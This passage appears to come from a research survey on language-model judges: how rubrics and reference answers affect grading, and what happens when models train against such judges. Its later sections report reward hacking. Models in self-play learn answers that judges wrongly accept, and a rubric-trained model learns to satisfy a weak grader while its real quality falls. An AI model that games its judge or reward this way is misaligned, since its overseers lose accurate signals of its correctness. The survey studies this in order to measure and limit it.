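Removing the rubric hurts more than removing the reference for both judges. The last row also answers a question that the Prometheus ablation left open, at least for prompted judges. If the two losses simply added up, GPT-4o without either input would reach

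0.666 − 0.075 − 0.028 = 0.563

A rubric and a reference answer each partly make up for the other's absence. A rubric raises GPT-4o's correlation by 0.075 when the judge has a reference and by 0.151 when it doesn't. For Llama, the gains are 0.086 and 0.235. With neither input, GPT-4o's correlation is 0.487 and Llama's is 0.346. Llama's would be 0.495 if removing both inputs lowered it only by the sum of the losses from removing each one separately.

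So a rubric matters most on prompts that have no reference. Writing out its reasoning also helps GPT-4o on those prompts, but much less. With neither a rubric nor a reference, reasoning raises its correlation from 0.422 to 0.487, and with both it makes no difference.

The rubric need not be long, since describing only scores 1 and 5 worked as well as describing all five. Whether it fits the prompt seems to matter more. *SoK* (2026), a survey of research on grading legal answers, concludes that controlled comparisons favor criteria written for the specific task over general ones.

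The reference matters more than the rubric on some tasks. *RAVEL* (2026) removed parts of a judge's prompt for several kinds of writing task and measured how often the judge and human raters preferred the same response. The reference added 36 points of agreement on the task of writing a whole text, while the rubric and the list of traits to look for added 11 to 13.5.

### A vague rubric and a specific one

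Suppose a user asks, "I put $120,000 into an account that pays 3% a year, compounded yearly. How much will I have after 30 years?" The correct answer is 120,000 × 1.03³⁰, or about $291,271. Response A adds 3% of the original sum each year and gets $228,000. Response B compounds the interest correctly but makes an arithmetic error and gets $281,271.

A vague rubric might ask only whether the answer is accurate and useful. A specific one might have three criteria:

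| Criterion | Response A | Response B | What the judge learns about the answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is the answer accurate and useful? | Depends on the judge | Depends on the judge | Nothing |
| Does it earn interest on earlier interest? | Fail | Pass | The method |
| Does it give a balance of about $291,271? | Fail | Fail | The result |
| Does it explain the calculation in plain words? | Depends on the wording | Depends on the wording | Nothing |

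With the vague rubric, a judge has to know about compound interest to reject A and redo the calculation to reject B. The criterion about interest on interest is enough to reject A but not B. With the criterion that states the balance, even a judge that can't calculate can reject both, so that criterion serves as a reference answer.

An experiment that removes the reference but keeps this rubric still gives the judge the answer. This could explain why Yamauchi and colleagues found such a small loss without references. *Grading Needs a Rubric, Not Intelligence* (2026) tried the reverse, keeping the official answer and deleting the criteria and score levels around it. The reliability of the marks was 0.888 with the answer alone and 0.880 with the full rubric, on a scale where 1 is perfect. The paper concludes that the official answer accounts for nearly all of the rubric's benefit. This can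 only be true of questions that have an official answer. A request for a metaphor about time has none, so every criterion in its rubric would resemble the one about plain words.

### Order, labels and the direction of the scale

A rubric's layout can also change the scores, even when its meaning stays the same. Li, Dou and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Scoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge*, tested this with a prompt adapted from Prometheus 2. Their five judges were GPT-4o, DeepSeek-V3, two sizes of Qwen3 and Mistral Small 24B, none of which is trained specifically as an evaluator. Prometheus 2 learned from one fixed layout, so it might be more sensitive to layout changes than these models.

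The standard prompt lists the rubric's score descriptions from 1 to 5 and includes no reference answer. On BiGGen Bench and FLASK, reversing or shuffling the descriptions, or replacing the numbers with letters or Roman numerals, changed each judge's Pearson correlation with human scores by at most 0.035. Listing the best score first helped all five judges on BiGGen Bench but only two on FLASK, where shuffling hurt all five. The effect can be larger for a small model: on Vicuna Bench, shuffling lowered Qwen3-8B's correlation with GPT-4.1's scores from 0.728 to 0.605.

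The score attached to a reference has a stronger effect. Li and colleagues gave the judges FLASK references labeled with scores from 1 to 5. When the label was between 1 and 4, DeepSeek-V3 and both Qwen models tended to give responses a score close to it. References labeled 5 produced the best agreement with people and didn't pull the scores toward 5. DeepSeek-V3 gave more than half of all responses a 5 when it had no reference, but its scores were less generous when it had a reference labeled 5.

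GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o wrote the lower-scoring references to deserve their scores, so the judges in this test saw worse answers as well as lower scores. The researchers could have isolated the effect of the score by keeping one answer and changing only its score. Either way, users are better off supplying a reference answer that deserves full marks, as Prometheus expects.

Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Semantics or Numerical Priors?*, made a larger change. They reversed the meaning of the numbers, so that 1 meant excellent and 5 meant poor, and converted the resulting scores back with the formula 6 − s. A judge that follows the descriptions should give the same verdict either way. Since judges don't always repeat their own scores, the researchers also ran the ordinary rubric twice and calculated

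bias = agreement between two ordinary runs − agreement between ordinary and reversed runs

On news summaries, Gemma 4 31B gave the same score in 97.7% of repeated cases, but only 80.8% after the reversal. For GPT-5.4, the figures were 86.2% and 81.9%. These figures measure exact agreement, which is a stricter test than the correlations in the 2025 study. Across seven prompted judges and five benchmarks, the bias was above zero in 34 of 35 combinations and above the paper's two-point threshold in 30. The tests again included no trained evaluators.

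The effects of changing a rubric's content are harder to predict. In *Quantifying the Statistical Effect of Rubric Modifications on Human-Autorater Agreement*, Huynh, Shelby and colleagues (2026) added background and three scored examples to rubrics for student essays. For word choice in one set of essays, GPT-4o's rank correlation with human graders rose from 0.452 to 0.554, while Llama 3.1 70B's fell from 0.547 to 0.507. A rubric edit that works for one judge therefore needs to be tested again before it is used with another.

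### Rubrics written by people and by models

Most users who have no reference answer also have no rubric for their prompt. A model can write one in seconds, much faster than an expert who has to think about each prompt. *RubricBench* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) compared model-written and expert-written rubrics on 1,147 pairs of responses with known human preferences. The prompts cover chat, instruction following, science and mathematics, coding and safety. For each prompt, two people independently wrote two to ten yes-or-no criteria without seeing the responses, and a senior reviewer merged their lists.

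The table shows how often each judge chose the preferred response, in percent.

| Judge | No rubric | Its own rubric | Human rubric |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 40.2 | 46.7 | 73.4 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 38.8 | 57.8 | 84.9 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 52.0 | 56.4 | 84.7 |
| GPT-5.1 | 51.5 | 54.6 | 82.9 |
| Qwen3.5-Plus | 56.9 | 59.3 | 84.2 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 57.3 | 60.4 | 82.5 |

Judges are 22 to 28 points more accurate with human rubrics than with rubrics they write themselves. GPT-4o-mini with a human rubric beats every stronger judge that uses its own rubric. Similarly, *No Free Labels* found that a small judge with an expert's reference could match or beat GPT-4o.

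The selection of pairs exaggerates how much a rubric helps. Zhang and colleagues looked for pairs in which the worse response was longer, better formatted or more confident, and for pairs on which judge models reasoned badly. This is why some judges score below 50% without a rubric. On ordinary pairs, a rubric would help them less. Trained evaluators also scored low without human rubrics: FARE 20B reached 54.5% and RM-R1 32B reached 44.6%. The paper doesn't report how either performs with human rubrics.

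The main weakness of the generated rubrics is that they omit many human criteria. Five methods of generating them recovered only 26% to 54% of the human criteria, and 54% to 76% of the generated criteria matched no human one. An unmatched criterion may be valid, but it can outweigh one that matters. Generating more rubrics barely helped. Gemini 3 Flash's accuracy stayed at about 57% however many it sampled, while two randomly chosen human criteria per prompt raised it to 75.4%.

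The savings question above is adapted from a RubricBench prompt in which the user never gives an interest rate. The human rubric requires a response to point this out, ask for the rate and avoid calculating from a guess. The model's rubric instead checks the mathematics using whatever rate the response assumes. The judge applies this rubric correctly but picks the worse response, because a response that invents a rate of 3% passes and one that asks for the rate fails for not giving a number.

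A judge may not make up for such an omission. *Curse of Knowledge* (2025) reports that judges given a rubric tend to overlook qualities it doesn't mention, so an incomplete rubric can be worse than none. The danger is clearest in RubricBench's safety pairs, where most judges chose the right response only 25% to 39% of the time with generated rubrics, but about 90% of the time with human rubrics, which say when a model should refuse.

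Zhang and colleagues conclude that models can apply good criteria but can't yet come up with them. A later method has nearly closed the gap with human rubrics on Zhang's benchmark. *Support Vector Rubrics* (2026) reports 82.8% accuracy, compared with 83.1% for human rubrics and 59.0% for self-generated ones, all with the same open judge. Human rubrics still lead on safety. A stronger model doesn't close the gap without a better method of writing rubrics. GPT-5.4 reached only 60.3% with rubrics it wrote in the usual way.

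### Splitting and filtering criteria

Shen, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Rubric Generation for Improving LLM Judge and Reward Modeling*, describe another such method, Recursive Rubric Decomposition, in detail:

1. A model reads the prompt and eight sample responses and proposes yes-or-no criteria.
2. If more than two of the samples meet a criterion, the model splits it into narrower ones, because a criterion that most responses meet can't separate good from better.
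3. One filter removes criteria that favor a weak model's responses over a strong model's. Another removes near-duplicates.
4. The splitting and filtering continue until the filters have rejected about 15 proposals. By then, the average rubric has grown from 7.4 criteria to about 20.
5. Criteria that tend to pass and fail together receive less weight, so that one quality doesn't count several times.

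The judge then checks each criterion separately, and a response's score is

score = Σ wₖ · gₖ

where gₖ is 1 if the response meets criterion k and 0 if it doesn't, and wₖ is the criterion's weight.

Shen and colleagues tested the method on JudgeBench, whose problems have known answers, and on PPE, a set of about 10,200 human preferences from a chatbot comparison site. The table gives accuracy in percent.

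| Rubric | GPT-4o, JudgeBench | GPT-4o, PPE | Llama 3.1 405B, JudgeBench | Llama 3.1 405B, PPE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 55.6 | 67.1 | 57.4 | 66.9 |
| Written from the prompt alone | 42.9 | 55.2 | 41.5 | 56.7 |
| Written from the prompt and samples | 66.8 | 64.7 | 56.0 | 65.9 |
| Full method, equal weights | 70.0 | 71.2 | 61.1 | 68.2 |
| Full method, adjusted weights | 73.3 | 73.7 | 64.8 | 70.9 |

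A rubric written from the prompt alone lowers accuracy by 10 to 16 points. Ties may explain part of the drop, because two responses that meet the same broad criteria get the same score and the judge can't choose between them. RubricBench found that self-generated rubrics helped a little, but its pairs were so misleading that judges without a rubric already had low accuracy, which left little room for a rubric to lower it.

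The gain on JudgeBench depends on which model writes the samples. GPT-4o reached 72.4% accuracy when Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote all the samples, but 62.3% when it wrote them itself. Shen and colleagues attribute this to exposure to different styles of reasoning. A simpler explanation is that Gemini solves more of the problems, so its correct results end up in the criteria. The rubric would then be a partial reference answer from a stronger model. Deleting every criterion that reveals a result and measuring accuracy again would test this.

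The same explanation works less well for PPE, because many of its prompts have no single answer to leak. On PPE, the full method adds 6.6 points for GPT-4o and 4.0 for Llama. These gains are probably a better guide to the method's value on open-ended prompts.

### Clearer to judges, but no closer to people

Disagreement between judges might be an easy way to find the weak points in a rubric. In *Agreement Without Alignment*, Han and Kim (2026) had five current judges score responses, found the rubric clauses on which the judges disagreed most, and asked Claude Opus 5.5 to clarify those clauses without giving it any human ratings.

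On news summaries, agreement among the judges rose by 0.069 on Krippendorff's alpha, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance. Clarifying the same number of other clauses, chosen at random, had almost no effect, so the gain depended on which clauses the model rewrote. But agreement with expert raters didn't improve (the change was −0.007, within the margin of error). On medical conversations and chatbot dialogues, neither kind of agreement rose enough to meet the criteria set in advance.

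A vague rubric clause can have several reasonable readings, and a model that rewrites it has to pick one. Nothing in the procedure favors the reading the human raters had in mind, so you still need some human ratings to tell whether the new version is better.

### When a judge misapplies a good rubric

Even with human rubrics, the highest accuracy on RubricBench is about 85%. Some of the remaining errors probably reflect debatable preferences, but others are the judge's mistakes. GPT-4o-mini and DeepSeek-V3.2 scored more than 11 points apart with the same human rubrics, so the difference must come from how they applied them.

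In one case, the rubric requires a complete piece of code that the user can paste in. The judge identifies response B as failing this requirement but still chooses it for its better explanation. In another, the rubric requires a screenplay about a real NFL quarterback. Neither response names one, and the judge picks the response that meets more of the other criteria, as if the requirement counted no more than the other four.

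*When Rubrics Do Not Decide* (2026) examined cases where the rubric leaves the winner open, for example because each response meets different criteria and the rubric doesn't rank them. Judges often chose a winner anyway. In 577 cases, the rubric didn't support the judge's choice, but the judge made the same choice when the responses changed places. Each time, the judge chose the response that met more criteria, although the instructions had ruled out deciding that way. Such a verdict may still match a human's, so agreement with people doesn't prove that a judge followed its rubric.

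Judges can also misjudge a single criterion. According to *RubricEval* (2026), GPT-4o correctly judged only 67.0% of yes-or-no criteria about form and 61.3% of those about order or sequence. A short program could check many of these criteria. *Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?* (2026) gives an example in which a judge contradicted the rubric by following a general habit, passing a response because it was in English like the user's prompt.

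Misapplication is harder to tell from omission when a whole group of judges makes the same mistake. In *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, Rao and Callison-Burch (2026) gave identical criteria to three inexpensive language models and two decision models, Jev and Perplexity's Decider. They compared the verdicts with human labels on 5,003 response-criterion pairs from seven benchmarks.

On all seven sets that use graded scales, the judges agreed with one another more than with people. For essays by learners of English, the average weighted kappa was 0.38 between Jev and the language models, but 0.18 between these judges and the human labels. On the 84 graded-scale items where Jev was most confident in a wrong verdict, the language models gave the same wrong answer 96.0% of the time, about twice as often as they would have if their errors were independent.

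These judges may all have misapplied the criteria in the same way, for example by giving too few top scores. Human raters used the top two levels for 36.3% of their essay ratings, while none of these judges used them for more than 4.2%. But the human raters worked from each benchmark's own instructions, while the judges read new versions of the rubrics. The raters may have followed conventions that the new versions leave out, such as how much to forgive a learner's minor errors.

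The Decider's results complicate both explanations. Given the same rubric, it matched the essay labels 51.0% of the time, about as often as individual raters matched their colleagues (51.4%). So the rubric was enough for one judge, unless the Decider had learned the missing conventions in training. Rao and Callison-Burch suggest giving the same rubric to untrained human readers. If those readers also scored the essays too low, the rubric would be the likelier cause. If they agreed with the original raters, the judges would be at fault.

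## Training against a judge when no reference answer exists

Most of the experiments so far graded a fixed set of responses. When a judge supplies the reward in training, the responses change as the model learns to produce whatever the judge scores highly. A judge that accepts few wrong answers at first may accept many more once the model has learned to produce the kind it misses. Kim and colleagues' trial of the first Prometheus as a reward model couldn't show this because it only used existing responses.

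### Self-play on math problems

Zhou (2026), in *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, measured the effect on GSM8K, a set of grade-school math problems with known answers. A Qwen3 model wrote four answers to each training question, then judged its own answers without a reference. Training then made the model more likely to give answers like those it had accepted and less likely to give answers like those it had rejected. The model had to answer in a short format without reasoning first, which kept its accuracy low.

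Zhou used the known answers only to measure true accuracy and compare it with the judge's pass rate (the share of answers it accepts). A program checked each final answer against the one in the dataset, but the judge never saw the result and it never affected the reward.

On 1,319 test questions, self-play raised the 4B model's pass rate from 0.716 to 0.938, while its accuracy went from 0.209 to 0.202. The judge accepted 65% of the wrong answers before training and 91% afterwards. In a control run that rewarded matches with the known answers instead, accuracy rose by about 0.03 and the gap between pass rate and accuracy barely changed, so rewarding the judge's verdicts caused the inflated pass rate.

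Self-play also raised the share of wrong answers that other judges accepted, from 76% to 92% for Gemma 3 12B and from 57% to 77% for the larger Qwen3-14B. Zhou also tested a panel of Qwen, Llama and Gemma judges that accepted an answer only when all of them did. The panel still accepted 65% of the wrong answers on average over three runs. When the panel supplied the reward, the share of wrong answers it accepted rose from 41% to 73%.

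Inflation isn't inevitable. When Gemma 3 12B was both the model in training and the judge, it occurred in three of five runs.

### How large the gap can get

Let a be the model's accuracy, t the share of correct answers the judge accepts, and f the share of wrong answers it accepts. The pass rate is then a·t + (1 − a)·f, and subtracting the accuracy gives

gap = (1 − a)·f − a·(1 − t) ≤ 1 − a

Before self-play, the 4B model's judge accepted 96.4% of correct answers and 65.1% of wrong ones. The formula gives 0.791 × 0.651 − 0.209 × 0.036 = 0.507, which matches the measured gap of 0.716 − 0.209.

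The gap can't exceed 1 − a, because a judge can accept at most 100% of the answers. The important measure is how close training brings the gap to that limit. The table sets a to the accuracy before training, as Zhou does.

| Model and task | Accuracy before training | Largest possible gap | Gap after self-play |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, GSM8K, no reasoning | 0.209 | 0.791 | 0.735 |
| Qwen3-8B, GSM8K, no reasoning | 0.320 | 0.680 | 0.620 |
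| Qwen3-4B, math with reasoning | 0.836 | 0.164 | 0.086 |
| Qwen3-4B, TruthfulQA | 0.893 | 0.107 | −0.041 |

Without reasoning, the gap for both models is more than 90% of its limit. With reasoning, it is about half of its limit, and on TruthfulQA, a set of factual questions, the judge is slightly too strict. So the danger is greatest when a model gets most answers wrong, which is also when it has the most to learn from a good reward.

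### A judge that answers first

Telling the judge to recompute the answer and reject when uncertain didn't help much. On 128 test questions, it still accepted 71.9% of the wrong answers. Zhou then made the judge write down its own answer before comparing it with the response's, and accept only if the two matched. With the response still in view, the judge accepted 1.2% of the wrong answers.

A judge that solves the problem independently can accept a wrong answer only by making the same mistake, so the share of wrong answers it accepts should not exceed its own error rate. This judge solves about 93% of the problems, so the limit is about 7%. The recomputing judge accepted wrong answers at ten times that rate, which suggests that the response it was grading had influenced its answer.

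Zhou also took the reward from a judge that never saw the response. In three runs, this judge accepted none of about 380 wrong answers. This reward prevented the inflation, but the model's math accuracy stayed flat.

The experiment favors the fix because the 4B model, which gets only 20% of the answers right in the short format, solves 93% of the problems when it works them out as a judge. In practice, a model near the limit of its ability may have a judge that can't solve the problems either. Zhou also tested programming problems, picking the judge's favorite of 16 programs instead of training a model. Writing a solution first cut the gap from 0.378 to 0.227 for an 8B judge but widened it from 0.588 to 0.637 for a 1.7B judge. Krumdick and colleagues similarly found that self-generated references helped mainly on questions the judge could answer.

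Another way to limit inflation is to correct the judge with a few known answers. *Calibrated Decision Rewards* (2026) turns a language model into a decision model and calibrates it with about a hundred labels. Training a model on this judge's rewards, without reference answers, improved its accuracy as much as training with the answer key did, and the gap between reward and actual correctness stayed stable. On 1,758 training problems that the starting model mostly failed, the judge's rewards still helped, but less than the answer key.

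Having the judge answer first works only when a program can match the final answer exactly. If a user asks for a metaphor about time, the judge can write one, but almost no good response will match it. Accepting only similar responses would penalize good metaphors that use another image, and accepting any that seem equally good would bring back the original problem. Zhou suggests the judge could commit to a rubric instead, but leaves this to future work.

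### The rubric reward

A rubric allows a reward without a single correct answer. Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rubrics as Rewards*, define the reward for a response as the weighted share of criteria it meets:

reward = Σ wⱼ · cⱼ / Σ wⱼ

Here cⱼ is 1 if the response meets criterion j and 0 if it doesn't, and wⱼ is the criterion's weight. Dividing by the total weight keeps the reward between 0 and 1 however long the rubric is. The weights are 1.0 for essential criteria, 0.7 for important ones, 0.3 for optional ones and 0.9 for avoiding a named pitfall.

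One of the paper's prompts asks how much sodium bicarbonate a patient with severely acidic blood should receive in the first four hours. The standard formula gives 780 units, but the reference answer recommends about 150 because correcting the acidity too quickly is dangerous. Suppose a response calculates 780 correctly and recommends the whole amount at once:

| Criterion, shortened | Weight | Met? |
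|---|---|---|
| Applies the right formula | 1.0 | Yes |
| Recommends about 150 units | 1.0 | No |
| Explains why the first dose is only partial | 0.7 | No |
| Shows the steps to 780, then notes the lower dose | 0.7 | First half only |
| Uses the patient's weight and blood values | 0.7 | Yes |
| Interprets the severity of the acidity | 0.3 | Yes |
| Avoids ignoring the risk of overcorrection | 0.9 | No |

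The weights add up to 5.3. A strict judge gives no credit for the half-met criterion, so the reward is 2.0 / 5.3 = 0.38. A lenient judge gives full credit, which raises it to 2.7 / 5.3 = 0.51. A dangerous recommendation can therefore earn about half of the maximum reward. Its effect on training depends on how this reward compares with those for other responses to the same prompt. If all of them recommend the full dose, training will favor the one with the best explanation of it.

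Gunjal and colleagues also tried giving the judge the whole rubric and asking for one overall score. This worked better than the weighted sum, perhaps because the judge can treat a serious failure as decisive.

### Rubrics written with and without a reference answer

The second criterion in the bicarbonate example contains the reference's main conclusion, so someone had to know that conclusion before writing the rubric. To measure how much this matters, Gunjal and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on 3,500 prompts from HealthBench, a set of clinical conversations with physician-written rubrics, and tested it on 1,000 others. GPT-4o-mini judged the responses during training, and the rubric rows use its overall score.

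| Source of reward | HealthBench score (%) |
|---|---|
| Judge's score, no rubric or reference | 23.9 |
| Judge's score, with reference | 31.7 |
| Rubric a model wrote without the reference | 32.0 |
| Rubric a model wrote with the reference | 35.9 |
| Rubric written by people | 34.8 |

A rubric written without a reference helps about as much as showing the judge the reference. Gunjal and colleagues write that even their weakest rubric reward clearly beats the reference, but a difference of 0.3 points on 1,000 prompts is too small to support that claim. Letting the rubric writer see the reference adds another 3.9 points, enough to match rubrics written by people.

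Using a better model to write the rubrics can make up part of this difference. In a further comparison without references, rubrics from o3-mini led to a score of 32.4%, and those from GPT-4o led to 34.2%. A fixed list of general criteria did worse than rubrics written for each prompt, which matches the judging results in the previous section.

The HealthBench scores also come from a judge with a rubric, and the paper names GPT-4o-mini for this role too, so a model could raise its score by learning what GPT-4o-mini accepts. GPQA-Diamond, a multiple-choice science test, is less exposed to this problem. The best rubric reward beat the judge's plain score by up to 7% (relative) on GPQA-Diamond, compared with up to 31% on HealthBench.

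### When the model learns to satisfy the judge

Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues tested this concern directly in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026). They trained the instruction-tuned version of Qwen2.5-7B with rubric rewards on medical and science prompts, using either GPT-4o-mini or the stronger open model GPT-OSS-120B to check whether responses met the criteria. A panel of GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 checked the same responses, but its judgments were not used in training.

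Every 25 steps, the researchers calculated the weighted share of the training judge's newly accepted criteria that all three panel members rejected. With GPT-4o-mini as the judge, this share rose from 39% to 65% on medical prompts and from 63% to 75% on science prompts. With GPT-OSS-120B, it stayed between 15% and 28% without an upward trend. Larger models trained against GPT-4o-mini showed the same rise on medical prompts.

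The weaker judge also limited what the model learned. On HealthBench, the model trained against GPT-4o-mini peaked at 0.293 after 200 steps and then lost a quarter of its gain, although its training reward kept rising. The model trained against GPT-OSS-120B reached 0.316 and was still improving when training ended. About a third of the wrongly accepted criteria had several parts, and the response met only some of them, as in the bicarbonate example.

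A stronger judge doesn't make up for what a rubric leaves out. Even with GPT-OSS-120B, judges given the rubric preferred the trained model, while judges without it preferred the model before training. The responses had become more complete but less accurate, concise and relevant. Mahmoud and colleagues suggest that this happened because the rubrics mostly reward responses for including things. Their evidence is that such criteria correlate with longer responses that contain more claims but receive lower ratings.

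### Counting errors instead of successes

Ikezogwo, Seyfioglu and colleagues argue in *When Rubrics Fail* (2026) that rubrics drawn from a single reference answer work badly when many outputs are valid. If the reference metaphor compares time with a river, a criterion such as "compares time with moving water" is too specific, because it fails an equally good metaphor that compares time with a thief. A criterion such as "uses a vivid image" avoids this but is so generic that most responses pass. The researchers propose counting errors instead, arguing that there are usually fewer kinds of error than kinds of good output.

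The test task was virtual try-on, where a model generates an image of a person wearing a chosen garment. The fabric can fall in many acceptable ways, but a wrong sleeve length or a changed face is clearly an error. The judge, GPT-5-mini, scored each image on the garment's fit, color and pattern, on realism and lighting, and on whether the rest of the photo stayed the same.

In the explicit version, the judge listed the errors and a formula turned the list into a score. This was too unstable, because the judge could list very different errors for nearly identical images, and the reward soon fell during training. In the implicit version, the judge counted errors internally and wrote only a short summary and a score from 0 to 1 for each aspect. The table gives the average severity-weighted error count after training, as evaluated by GPT-5, where lower is better.

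| Training reward | Garment shown flat | Garment worn by a model |
|---|---|---|
| None | 6.02 | 5.49 |
| Rubric | 5.60 | 5.53 |
| One overall score | 5.37 | 5.28 |
| Implicit error count | 5.31 | 5.20 |

Training with error counts works best, but training with a single overall score comes close, so the results are stronger evidence against the rubrics than for counting errors. The measure used to compare the models also counts errors, which may favor the model trained with error counts, although that model led on the paper's other measures too.

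The experiment doesn't test the argument about references. No ideal image existed, so a model wrote the rubrics without one. A fair test would compare rubrics written from one expert reference with rubrics written from several for the same task, to see whether the single-reference rubrics reject more good outputs.

The method also needs errors that a judge can find. A dull metaphor about time contains no mistake, and neither does an empty response.

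### Rewarding support, coverage or both

In text generation, a reward for avoiding errors can teach a model to say less. *From Refuse to Richness* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) compared five rewards for long factual answers, using 4,000 training prompts, half of them with a source document. GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3 Flash each wrote a rubric of required and optional points for every prompt, and a third model merged the two.

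The rewards use four measures. Support, G, is 1 if the judge finds no unsupported or contradicted sentence, and 0 otherwise. Coverage, C, is 0.8 times the share of required points that the answer covers. An answer that covers them all earns up to 0.2 more for optional points. With five required and four optional points, for example, an answer that covers four required points scores 0.64, and one that covers all five and one optional point scores 0.85. Preference, P, is 1 if a judge prefers the answer to one from the starting model. F is the number of supported sentences.

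| Reward | Formula |
|---|---|
| Support only | G |
| Support and general detail | G + 0.1·log(1 + F) + 0.1·P |
| Support and rubric | 0.5·G + 0.5·C |
| Support, rubric and preference | 0.5·G + 0.4·C + 0.1·P |
| Rubric only | C |

The researchers trained Qwen3-4B and an 8B Llama model that had learned reasoning from DeepSeek-R1. The next table gives the percentage of answers with full support, the average coverage, and how often a judge preferred the model's creative writing to a fixed opponent's.

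| Reward | Qwen: support | Coverage | Writing wins | Llama: support | Coverage | Writing wins |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 21.4 | 45.9 | 20.8 | 20.6 | 36.4 | 4.6 |
| Support only | 41.2 | 33.4 | 10.8 | 51.2 | 16.3 | 1.6 |
| Support and general detail | 30.8 | 41.8 | 20.6 | 49.6 | 22.3 | 2.4 |
| Support and rubric | 25.8 | 48.0 | 18.0 | 49.9 | 45.7 | 2.8 |
| Support, rubric and preference | 27.3 | 49.9 | 29.2 | 38.2 | 46.1 | 5.8 |
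| Rubric only | 9.7 | 54.6 | 37.6 | 14.9 | 52.8 | 5.6 |

Rewarding only support roughly doubles the share of fully supported answers but lowers coverage and cuts writing wins by at least half. In early runs, the Llama model's answers shrank so quickly that Wang and colleagues had to add a penalty for very short ones. Rewarding only coverage does the reverse. Only the reward combining support, rubric and preference improves both models on support, coverage and writing. It also improves both on CL-bench, a separate test scored with checklists.

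Longer answers partly explain the low support under the rubric-only reward, because one unsupported sentence fails the whole answer. On FACTS Grounding, where every prompt has a document, the untrained Qwen model averaged 9.7 factual sentences per answer, and 45.7% of its answers had full support, according to one of the two judges. After training with the rubric-only reward, it averaged 28.5 sentences, and 27.1% of its answers had full support. If every sentence had the same independent chance of being supported, these figures would imply a chance of about 92% before training and 96% after. This rough estimate suggests that the model made more errors because it wrote more sentences, not because each sentence was less likely to be supported.

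The rewards did little when the models had to answer questions from memory. When the trained Qwen model was asked about people without being given a document, at most 1% of its answers were fully supported, whichever reward it was trained with. A rubric can require someone's birthplace, but the model may not know it.

In creative writing, judges without a rubric preferred the rubric-trained model, which seems to contradict the results of Mahmoud and colleagues. The difference may come from the tasks, since an invented detail does harm in a medical answer but not in a story.

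### References from a stronger model

When a prompt has no reference answer, a stronger model can write one. Shi and colleagues found that their judges chose better between responses when given GPT-4o's answers as references, and they also tested model-written references in training. DeepSeek-V3 wrote references for 60,000 general prompts for about $40. They first trained Llama 3 8B and Qwen2.5-7B to imitate these answers. Each model then wrote five new responses to every prompt, judged them against each other, and trained on the best and the worst.

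The table gives scores on AlpacaEval and Arena-Hard, where a judge compares the model's answers with those of a version of GPT-4.

| Training | Llama: AlpacaEval | Llama: Arena-Hard | Qwen: AlpacaEval | Qwen: Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation only | 53.9 | 42.2 | 48.8 | 56.5 |
| Then own verdicts, no reference | 67.5 | 53.8 | 65.1 | 71.8 |
| Then own verdicts, with reference | 73.1 | 58.7 | 70.0 | 74.1 |
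| Then a trained reward model | 73.9 | 58.6 | 66.8 | 72.2 |

Giving the judge the reference adds 2.3 to 5.6 points, which brings it level with ArmoRM, a reward model trained on preferences. But judging without references already provides 70% to 87% of the gain over imitation, though that judge had some help from learning from the same references in the first stage.

Compared with judging without references, using references from the weaker GPT-4o-mini raised the Llama model's score by only 1.8 points on AlpacaEval but by 16.6 on Arena-Hard. The Arena-Hard gain was three times the gain from DeepSeek's references, which is hard to explain, so the size of any single gain is uncertain.

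Llama and Qwen both made large gains in coding and math. On creative tasks, Llama's gains were considerable, but Qwen's were smaller. This fits earlier evidence that references help less when a prompt has many good answers. Scoring the reference and the response separately, as *QUEST* does, reduces this problem because a response with a different structure can then score higher than the reference.

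### Guidance learned from ranked answers and examples

Preference data can also replace a reference, because someone can judge which of two answers is better without having a perfect answer. In *OpenRubrics*, Liu, Xu and colleagues (2025) give a model a prompt with a preferred and a rejected answer, and ask it to write a rubric of criteria that explain the preference. They keep a rubric only if a judge using it picks the preferred answer. They then train one model to write such rubrics from the prompt alone and another to judge with them.

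In *Beyond Rubrics*, Yue, Wu and colleagues (2026) instead write one guide for a whole domain, such as math or safety. A model studies a judge's verdicts on 100 labeled examples and proposes several procedures for judging. They keep the procedures that work best on those examples, and the model adds principles to them.

In *Prompt-Level Reward Specifications for Open-Ended Post-Training*, Weng, Hu and colleagues (2026) use neither preferences nor reference answers. GPT-5 writes a rubric from the prompt, and another model writes small programs to check requirements such as a word limit. The reward averages the rubric score, the share of program checks passed and an overall score from the judge.

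| Method | Starting judge | Accuracy before (%) | Accuracy after (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liu and colleagues | Qwen3-8B | 57.7 | 70.1 |
| Yue and colleagues | Qwen3-8B | 57.0 | 70.5 |
| Weng and colleagues | Qwen3-30B-A3B | 66.3 | 78.1 |

The gains are all between 11 and 14 points, but only the last two rows use the same benchmark, RewardBench 2. In the first row, the starting judge writes its own rubrics, which can lower accuracy. Yue and colleagues found that Qwen3-8B's accuracy fell from 57.0% to 50.6% when it wrote a rubric first. With rubrics from the *OpenRubrics* writer, its accuracy was 51.3%, and the complete *OpenRubrics* system reached only 54.4%. So the rubrics from ranked answers didn't carry over well to this test.

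The domain guides may improve accuracy partly by capturing how the benchmark labels its answers, because the 100 examples come from the same benchmark. Qwen3-8B improved most on safety, from 69.6% to 93.3%, where the right verdict depends heavily on what the benchmark's makers think a model should refuse. Matching the labelers' preferences this way might be useful to someone who needs a reward for a particular product, since it takes only 100 labeled examples.

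### From better judging to better training

A judge can become more accurate on such tests without providing better rewards for training. *Chasing the Tail* (2025) argues that success depends mainly on telling very good responses apart, because training makes those responses more likely. The paper therefore builds its rubrics from existing strong responses.

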